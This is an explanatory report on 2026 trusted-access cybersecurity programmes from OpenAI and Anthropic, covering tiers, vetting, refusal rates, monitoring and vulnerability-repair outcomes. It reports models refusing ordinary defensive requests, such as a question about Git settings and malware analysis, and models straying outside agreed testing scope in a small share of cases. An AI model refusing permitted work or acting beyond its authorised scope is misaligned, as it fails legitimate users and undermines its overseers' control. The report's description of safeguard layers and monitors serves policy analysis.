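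### Whether a head start helps against adaptive tools

Almost all of the evidence for giving defenders a head start concerns software flaws. Landolt and colleagues model the race to patch them, and Mosk counts disclosures of them. Detecting malware that changes to avoid detection is a different task, so this evidence may not apply to it.

A repaired flaw stays repaired on every computer that installs the fix. Detection has no similar backlog for defenders to clear, because attackers can keep producing new disguises. It most closely matches the last row of the head-start table, where new problems arrive faster than defenders can clear the old ones.

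Withholding an advanced model also can't give defenders a head start against the kinds of evasion that budget models already manage, as they did in BypassGym. It might delay attackers from gaining harder skills, such as changing plans during an intrusion that defenders are actively resisting.

Early access could still help the companies that make security products. They could have an advanced model produce thousands of evasive programs in a lab, then train their behavioural detection on the ones it misses. In *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense*, Frank (2026) writes that defenders build better defences when they can examine and reproduce attackers' methods. SpecterOps is a security company whose business is this kind of work. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) suggests keeping offensive agents in closed test environments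 and using them to train defensive agents that are safe to release. Attackers can buy the improved product and test against it, as the owner of the lab that Sophos found did, so it is unknown how long such training stays useful.

Repairing software flaws helps indirectly against malware that evades detection, because the malware still has to reach a computer and spread, and fewer flaws leave it fewer ways to do so. But malware can also get in without a software flaw, for example when an employee opens a fake invoice.

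Fuller access has a more direct use in malware analysis. An analyst taking apart an unfamiliar program needs a model that will discuss it, but this was among the tasks that models refused most in the student competition. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman advises companies to get their teams approved for incident response and malware analysis, and to practise, before an attack. Brockman is a co-founder of OpenAI and is recommending its product, but the advice about timing is sound, because a team that applies for access after the first alert will spend part of the attack waiting for approval.

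## How the access programmes work

To check whether it has repaired a public vulnerability, a hospital needs an exploit for it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the company's models answered a request for such an exploit at different levels of access. The vulnerability was a critical flaw, announced five months earlier, in a widely used web framework.

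A request for an exploit could fail from an ordinary account. An automated message might flag the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk, or GPT-5.5 might decline and offer a version scanner and detection rules instead. For a user with trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote a deliberately vulnerable test server, an exploit for it and a set of instructions.

The user then asked for a test against a live server. Even with trusted access, GPT-5.5 declined and offered a check that did not involve the exploit. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version OpenAI had trained to refuse less, built a tool for use on live servers and tried it on the test server. Nobody in the published example checked who owned the live server, and OpenAI was relying on what it already knew about the account.

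### Four layers between a request and an answer

Account permissions come first because they determine which models a user can reach and which safeguards apply. In Daybreak, OpenAI's current programme, an administrator must still switch on access for particular users or projects after approval, and anyone using Codex through a ChatGPT login must also turn it on before making the request. If the hospital's analyst forgets, the usual safeguards apply. These steps are inconvenient, but they also mean that an intruder who takes over a receptionist's account gets no extra help.

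The next layer is the safeguard classifier. It can block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model before the first one finishes answering. The classifier is a separate system, so a developer can relax it for one customer without changing the model.

The model's own refusals are harder to adjust because they come from its training. OpenAI has mostly dealt with this by training separate versions that refuse less. Daybreak's two tiers, launched in August 2026, each changed a different layer. Daybreak Blue removed the system-level checks from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separately trained model. On OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, Blue raised the share that Sol completed only from 1.5 to 2.0 percent, so nearly all of the obstacle to that kind of work was in the model.

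OpenAI warns customers approved for Blue that they may still meet system-level blocks as well as refusals by the model. An error code or a notice about rerouting points to a system-level block, while a written reply that declines the task is a refusal. OpenAI's statement in August that Blue "removes" the system-level guardrails was therefore too strong, at least for the programme as it now runs.

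The developer continues monitoring after the hospital gets its answer. Monitoring can pick up patterns that aren't visible in any single request, which is how Anthropic eventually caught GTG-1002. The developer can then close the account, but it can't take back an exploit the user has already copied.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden answer, rose from 27 percent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach "High", the second-highest level on its scale of dangerous cyber abilities.

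In February 2026, OpenAI launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the pilot reduced obstacles for defenders the company trusted, and research teams that needed more permissive models could ask for an invitation. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, making or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

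In April OpenAI opened the programme to thousands of individuals and organisations and added GPT-5.4-Cyber (CyberScoop, *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber program*). It also gave AISI and CAISI that model so they could test its abilities and safeguards. In May OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure.

Until June, approved organisations mainly used the models on their own systems. OpenAI then started a partner programme that let security vendors build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A water company with no security staff could benefit from these products without applying for access itself, which is close to what *Asymmetry by Design* recommended for such companies.

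The Blue and Red tiers launched in August. Blue is for most security teams and covers malware analysis, incident response, secure code review and checking that fixes work. Red is for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and for advanced vulnerability research.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved Red customers. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) attributes the limit to concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if misused. OpenAI plans to give all Red customers access, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

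The purpose of these special models has changed over the year. OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. GPT-6 Cyber is both more permissive and more capable. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026), said it beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds that the company trained the model to stay "within the scope that researchers set". Staying within scope matters more for a model that will attack live systems on request, because a mistake could put it inside somebody else's network.

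### How a capability rating triggers restrictions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's own policy for deciding which safeguards a dangerous ability requires. "Critical" is the level above High. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it in cybersecurity by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, without human help.
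- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, the company concluded that Astra had reached the level, the first OpenAI model to do so.

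Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of exploit writing, but its training data might have included some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August, all in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also worked with experts to have Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. In one test, Astra's exploit could run commands on a computer once the user opened a web page. In another, an exploit gave an ordinary user account full control.

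This evidence fits the first condition better than the second. It comes from a browser and an operating system, so whether it covers "many" systems is partly a judgement, though OpenAI erred on the side of caution. Evidence closer to the second condition came later, from AISI's Zero Energy range.

OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. But the rating required stronger safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to build and test them. It trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes two other changes. Astra can refuse a wider range of requests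 from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk, and automated monitors run whenever it uses software tools.

The public version of Astra reviews and patches code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI planned to give fuller access first to a small group of testers and then to Blue users, who were still waiting for it three months later.

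| OpenAI model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Same safeguards as the public | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Same safeguards as the public | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

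As an exception, Blue users in an organisation that also has Red approval can get fewer refusals on the three models in the second row.

The hospital loses little when the flaw is already known, because GPT-6 Sol accepts such requests and even GPT-5.5 could write the exploit in May. Blue users lose more on hard problems that only the newest models can solve. As under *Asymmetry by Design*, a high rating for exploit writing also restricts malware analysts. Those with Blue access get the same safeguards on Astra as the public.

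OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, on a scale it wrote itself. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval, which fits the pattern of tighter access at a higher rating.

### Identity checks, promises and hardware keys

An individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check. They also need a hardware security key, a physical device used to log in. OpenAI first told existing users to have one by 1 September 2026, then moved the deadline to 1 October. It doesn't accept login credentials stored on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager, because it wants a credential that can't be copied off the device. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the technical standard, points out that a phishing email cannot steal a physical key. Users without a security key fall back to ordinary access.

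A hardware key makes it much harder for a criminal to take over a vetted account remotely. Developers also ask about the applicant's work, because a key doesn't show what its owner intends to do.

Organisations apply through a separate route, set out in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The identity-verification company Persona checks the business, and OpenAI then decides whether it is eligible and for which tier. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee access. A Red customer must make its staff log in through a single company-controlled system. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests through the programming interface only from approved network addresses.

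The onboarding guide also suggests that new customers test their access by asking the model for an exploit of the web-framework flaw that OpenAI used in its May example. In a good result, the model produces the same before-and-after test that the hospital needed.

Customers also make a legal promise to work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and not to give their own customers access to Daybreak. These promises give OpenAI clear grounds for removing a customer who breaks them, and make it harder for a dishonest insider to claim a misunderstanding. They don't block improper requests, however, and OpenAI can't easily check whether a hospital, for example, owns the server it names.

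The strongest models come with the closest monitoring. Automated monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions, and stop work that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task ends. Johnson reports that OpenAI added further monitoring for rule-breaking to GPT-6 Cyber, along with more frequent check-ins with the company when a request calls for high-risk behaviour.

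Monitoring can conflict with confidentiality, because a customer investigating a break-in may be handling patients' records or stolen passwords. Daybreak approval does not exempt anyone from OpenAI's normal data storage. Customers with a separate exemption generally need to set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

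Anthropic's programme began with a single access level. Since 6 October 2026 it has had three, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. All three offer the same models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, but the safeguards differ. OpenAI's higher tiers also give access to additional models.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists activities that stay prohibited at every tier:

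- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system so that nobody can use it
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

Other work depends on the tier. Defense Access covers malware analysis, incident response, building detection rules, and assessing and validating vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds exploit development, offensive tools and authorised simulated attacks. Specialized Access is for the few teams that test systems like power grids and the networks banks use to transfer money, and for research into the most severe techniques.

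The hospital's request is a borderline case for Defense Access. Checking whether a known flaw is exploitable sounds like validation, which Defense Access includes, but the hospital may have to develop an exploit to do it. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still meet refusals and blocks while it refines the safeguards. If the hospital were blocked, it might struggle to move up to Red Team Access, which is for organisations that have their own offensive team or whose main business is testing. An organisation that relies on outside testers should have the testing firm apply instead.

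Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. They need a paid plan and government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work and attests to its security controls.

For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence that the applicant does offensive work. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither must be at least a year old, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers and provide recent proof of work, such as a client reference. An in-house team must show that its organisation has an established security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

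Checking a defender's certificates or client history is stricter than checking identity, and this evidence is much harder for an attacker to fake quickly. A capable newcomer who has neither will also find the check hard to pass.

Red Team Access allows up to 75 approved users and Specialized Access up to 25. Both require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Defense Access has lighter requirements and no default limit on users, but Anthropic will tighten those requirements on 15 December 2026. Applicants will then need a login method that phishing can't defeat and will have to stop using API keys, the stored credentials that let programs use a model.

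Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access, for which it reviews each organisation together with the US government. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

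Anthropic wrote in the October version of its rules that, as well as evidence of an organisation's own skill and security, it considers whether someone could divert the model's abilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Participants must let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, unless they have an exemption. By default, both people and software review suspicious activity. Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to work for clients. Its staff may then use Claude on a client's behalf, but the client receives only the finished report or repaired code. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products, as long as customers can't direct the model or see its raw output.

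The two companies have partly swapped positions since April, when OpenAI favoured wider access than Anthropic did. By December, an independent researcher could apply to use Anthropic's Mythos models for malware analysis with relaxed safeguards, but had no normal way to apply for similar access to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI still offers individuals access with fewer refusals on several older or smaller models.

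### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase. In all, about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. They could use it to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source projects, and to run penetration tests (simulated attacks that look for a way in).

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners agreed to share information and good practice as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to publish what it had learned within 90 days.

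The first group was strong in software and computing but had few members from other essential industries. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, including more from power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

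That brought Glasswing's total to roughly 200. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools, so Glasswing had reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

Anthropic has been merging Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program since October. Members keep the models they already use on their existing terms, and for newer models they move to Specialized Access without another review. Anthropic describes this tier as one for high-risk offensive testing, so it is an odd fit for a company that only wants to scan its own code, but the move ensures that no member drops to a lower level of access.

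### Access through Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business were among Glasswing's launch partners, and they also distribute these models to other companies. Customers can use the Cyber Verification Program through all three companies' cloud services, but Anthropic decides whom to approve. Amazon's Bedrock service also offers Daybreak Blue and Red to customers whom OpenAI has approved. A hospital that already keeps its systems with one of these providers can use the model there, but it must still pass the developer's vetting.

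The choice of provider affects monitoring. On one of Google's services, customers must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. Bedrock can't yet support human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic limits the programme there to organisations exempt from data retention.

### Rules in force in December 2026

The table leaves out the separate arrangements for security vendors and client work. The usage policies of both companies still apply at every tier.

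| Tier | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What stays blocked | What the developer monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Verified adults and organisations, in supported regions | Malware analysis, incident response and vulnerability checks, with fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol | Cyber-specific models; usually also fewer refusals on Astra and other newer models; unauthorised testing | Signs of misuse; the model's reasoning and actions on Astra |
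| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Approved organisations; individuals only by exception | Advanced security testing, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on Astra | GPT-6 Cyber without separate approval; unauthorised testing; some high-risk requests | As for Blue |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | OpenAI's most capable cyber model | Unauthorised testing; some high-risk requests | As for Red, with more frequent check-ins and extra monitoring for rule-breaking |
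| Anthropic Defense Access | Verified individuals and organisations on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response and vulnerability validation, including on Mythos models | Exploit development and red teaming; everything on the prohibited list | Retained data, with human review of flagged activity unless exempt |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations with proven offensive teams, up to 75 users | Exploit development, offensive tools and authorised simulated attacks | High-risk testing of critical infrastructure; everything on the prohibited list | As for Defense Access |
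| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, up to 25 users; existing Glasswing members | Testing of critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques | Everything on the prohibited list | As for Defense Access |

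## What defenders have gained so far

When OpenAI launched Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in August 2026, it also published a test of how often its models complete advanced security requests. The requests included getting past a login, giving an ordinary user account full control, and combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the public safeguards | 1.5% |
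| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI counted how often a model responded to a request, not how often its code worked, so the test measures willingness. GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95 percent of these requests but scored only 32.1 percent on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. The two tests use different tasks, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but customers will get a working exploit less than 95 percent of the time.

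Training a model to refuse less didn't make it better at everything. GPT-5.6 Sol, the ordinary model, beat the specialist GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to Cyber's shorter reports. With Blue access, Sol also did best on a harder exploit benchmark when each attempt was limited to 300 turns. A team that mainly needs to find and report flaws in its own code may be better off with Sol.

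Blue hardly differs from public access here because Sol's own training still leads it to refuse. One sample request was for a program that gets past the protection on login data stored on a Mac. Sol refused with or without Blue, GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. But most of these requests are work for Red customers, so the 2.0 percent figure is almost no guide to whether Blue would help a hospital. Blue is meant for jobs like malware analysis, where it could make a much larger difference because the models in the student competition refused about a third of such requests.

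GPT-6 Cyber, which followed in November, scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026), OpenAI also tested the model without the safety instructions that it normally adds, and found that it avoided systems outside the agreed scope in 99.93 percent of cases, up from 94.49 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. That reduces lapses from about one case in 18 to one in 1,400. This probably matters more to a company that tests live systems than a higher completion rate, which could have risen by only five points.

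### Work that safeguards blocked

Many complaints about refusals are too vague to check, but a few defenders have published the details of theirs. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code in April to look for interesting patterns in some new settings of Git, a program developers use to track code changes. A safeguard blocked the request. The error message suggested applying to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or switching to an older Claude model. Helton applied, and Anthropic approved the application a few days later.

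Helton had asked about the features of a common tool, not for malware. The block meant waiting a few days or using an older model, which is a nuisance in research but would be serious during an intrusion. Hugging Face's security team ran into such a block in July while investigating a break-in at the company.

Less detail is available on what defenders gain once the blocks are gone. Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that older models had failed at for weeks. OpenAI chose that testimonial for its launch announcement, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer refusals and how much from a more capable model.

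### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* states that "a vulnerability report does not protect an organization". Somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who have to write and release a repair that users then have to install. Announcements tend to give the number of flaws found, which is higher than the number confirmed or repaired and is the poorest measure of how many users are protected.

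By June 2026, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, around 200 for each of the roughly 50 partners in about eight weeks of work. Anthropic gave no matching count of repairs, and wrote that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching. The partners were mostly scanning their own code, so they usually didn't have to persuade anyone else to fix the flaws they found. Many were also using Mythos Preview to write the patches.

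OpenAI's best-documented results are in Firefox. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, confirmed and classified as high severity. It also showed that 30 known flaws were worse than people had thought. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports, according to Bot Mutiny. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users probably got those fixes without doing anything.

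The Linux results are larger and harder to interpret. OpenAI built a system in which AI agents look for flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), check that they are real, try to exploit them and write patches. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that one run cost $1.2 million and produced working exploits and patches for 948 flaws. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw.

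Each of these flaws would let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it, so they mostly help attackers who have already got in. About a third were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, so around 630 may have been new. The headline's "found and patched" is also an overstatement. OpenAI generated patches, but the kernel's maintainers have to review and accept them, and then the companies and volunteers who distribute Linux have to ship them. OpenAI reports that the maintainers are moving quickly.

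Outsiders often can't check such claims until the fixes are public. In August OpenAI announced flaws in Chrome, a mobile operating system, a database and an operating system kernel, but it named only Chrome. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* (2026), one Chrome flaw had a public fix, while hundreds of kernel findings were waiting in a disclosure process that outsiders couldn't see.

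### Anthropic's ledger and the repair bottleneck

Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes enough data to follow the flaws it finds through most of these stages. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

| Stage | Number on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
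| Candidates that outside reviewers had checked | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Marked as reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The 217 fixes amount to 0.6 percent of the 37,966 findings, mainly because Anthropic had not yet reported most of the candidates to maintainers or anyone else. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities and has tracked the project since it began, makes the same comparison in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and calls the result "a staggering failure".

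A fairer comparison uses only the reported flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's count of 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers, in addition to 217 marked as fixed, so the repair rate was about 4 percent. Many of the reports were recent, as only 2,096 flaws were listed as reported in early September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Still, the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 over those two months.

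The ledger also seems to leave out many repairs. By 9 November VulnCheck had found 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) that credited Anthropic, about twice the number the company had marked as fixed. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that 629 of the 5,087 flaws had confirmed patches. The number of recorded fixes had nearly tripled in four weeks, while the number of flaws reported had not changed. Anthropic updates its records in occasional batches, so some of that increase probably comes from fixes made earlier.

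So about one in eight reported flaws had a known repair by the end of November. That is much better than 0.6 percent, but nearly 4,500 flaws that Anthropic had reported were still not confirmed as patched. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software and leaves out anything that Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly patches in its own products. The ledger is therefore a poor measure of Glasswing as a whole, though it measures the open-source bottleneck well.

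Part of the bottleneck is at Anthropic. Reviewers had checked only 17 percent of the candidates, and in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic identifies its "human capacity to validate" as the limit. The service, OSS Scanner, gives free regular scans to projects that sign up. VulnCheck objects that the service moves the work of checking from Anthropic to the maintainers.

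VulnCheck's example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had received 34 reports that are now public. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had not yet assessed the other nine. They therefore accepted 24 percent of the reports they had assessed, whereas Anthropic's reviewers confirmed 94 percent of the candidates they checked. The two groups may be answering different questions, because a reviewer can confirm that a bug exists while the maintainer decides that no attacker could use it. One project is also a small sample. Still, maintainers have to read every report, including those that turn out not to matter.

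The share of reviewed candidates that were confirmed rose from 91 to 94 percent between late August and early November, but not simply because the findings improved. The number of reviewed candidates rose by 1,368 over that period, while the number confirmed rose by 1,433. Anthropic must have changed the status of at least 65 candidates that reviewers had already checked, or changed how it counts them, though there may be a good reason for this.

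Repairs go faster when one organisation controls the whole process. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, though some may be minor. For outside projects, it plans a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws from January 2027. A deadline may speed up repairs at projects with paid staff, but it doesn't provide staff for projects that have none. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also see repair as the bottleneck.

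### A record number of vulnerabilities

VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by 9 November. By mid-November the total had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 percent.

If the share of vulnerabilities that are exploited stays at 1.4 percent, the number exploited grows with the total, reaching 1,400 out of 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 out of the 2025 total. The share should have fallen if AI had mostly been adding obscure flaws that no attacker wanted. It could also rise later, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws published this autumn.

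Two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, or 0.45 percent, are known to have been used in attacks, compared with the usual 1.4 percent. VulnCheck takes the low rate as a sign that the flaws are not very dangerous. But a successful defensive programme would also produce a low rate, because it aims to repair flaws before attackers learn about them. Chance could also explain the difference, since the usual rate would mean about six of the 442.

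### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, recounts that in 2024 researchers found several bugs in PHP that looked worrying, but they went unrepaired because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a security team called Calif used AI to help develop working exploits. The exploits used two flaws, now known as PHP2Shell, that were more than a decade old and let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

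Calif informed the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, and the fix was ready months later. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers already knew about one of the bugs. They had reasonably given it low priority because it was hard to exploit, but AI later made exploiting it easier.

The Foundation planned to release the details and the patch together on 21 October, but someone leaked the flaws a day early, according to Poireault (2026) in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the earliest known attempted attack to 17 October, three days before the leak, so the leak can't explain it. Either the details had already got out, or an attacker had found the flaws independently.

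Mass exploitation attempts began shortly after the patches came out. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes website operators spending the day trying to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it had installed properly. The release covered only four recent versions of PHP, and many servers ran outdated ones. Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

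The feared wave of break-ins mostly didn't happen. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but that there were no reports of mass exploitation. Whittaker concluded at the end of the month that defenders had largely averted the wave. A few days later, Ferreira's headline described the exploit as "ravaging" servers, but heavy scanning and attempted attacks are easy to mistake for successful ones.

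It is hard to say how much the early discovery helped. Having a patch ready on the day of the attack clearly mattered, and without Calif's months of warning the maintainers would still have been writing one. But Calif's work also turned some dormant bugs into an emergency. Whether the benefit outweighed that harm depends on how soon an attacker with a similar model would have done the same, and the attempt on 17 October suggests it might have been very soon.

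### Detecting and stopping live attacks

There is little public evidence that trusted access has helped anyone detect or stop an attack in progress. Anthropic lists automated threat detection and response among the uses of Mythos Preview, but gives no results. SpecterOps' example is about vulnerability research. Nearly all the figures the programmes have published are counts of flaws.

There is evidence that AI helps defenders. In simulated networks, AI defenders greatly reduced attackers' success in some scenarios, and Hugging Face's team used AI to reconstruct a break-in at the company within hours. But this evidence doesn't show that defenders need privileged access to get that help. Small models did as well as leading ones in several of the simulations, and Hugging Face used a model that anyone can download.

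Figures are also lacking because companies rarely publish attacks that they stopped, and because a security product can combine several models with older detection methods, so its vendor may not know which one stopped an attack. A useful measure would be the time from the first alert to containment, recorded before and after a team gets access. Microsoft's timeline for QNET shows that defenders can record this precisely.

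### How much of this is due to privileged access

None of the programmes has had a control group of similar defenders without access. The participants are mostly large software companies and specialist security teams, which would have found more flaws in 2026 anyway as publicly available models improved.

The clearest effect of access is on refusals. OpenAI gave the same requests to each model, so the rise from 2.0 to 95.0 percent reflects a real difference in what Blue and Red customers could get in August. The comparison does not show whether Red customers then repaired more flaws.

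The most useful comparison of results comes from the Linux project. With the same supporting software, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws and GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948, almost six times as many. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but Sol refuses many requests to develop exploits, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to skill. Sol was also no longer OpenAI's best general model by November. OpenAI ran the project itself, with its own engineers and a budget of more than a million dollars, so an approved hospital should not expect similar results.

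The counts of flaws probably overstate the net gain. Anthropic's ledger listed only two duplicates in September and more than 1,650 in November. VulnCheck says other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. If so, many of those flaws would have come to light without Anthropic. Mosk found that outside researchers reported fewer flaws in the Glasswing companies' software, which also suggests a smaller net gain, because the partners may have found some flaws that outsiders would otherwise have reported.

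Privileged access also seems to account for only a small part of the year's record number of CVEs. About 0.5 percent were credited to Anthropic. That understates Glasswing's share, because partners can publish flaws under their own names. Even so, other finders would account for most of the increase unless the partners' share is very large. The Next Web reported that the researchers in the PHP case had used OpenAI and Google models, and it is unclear whether they needed special permission for any of that work.

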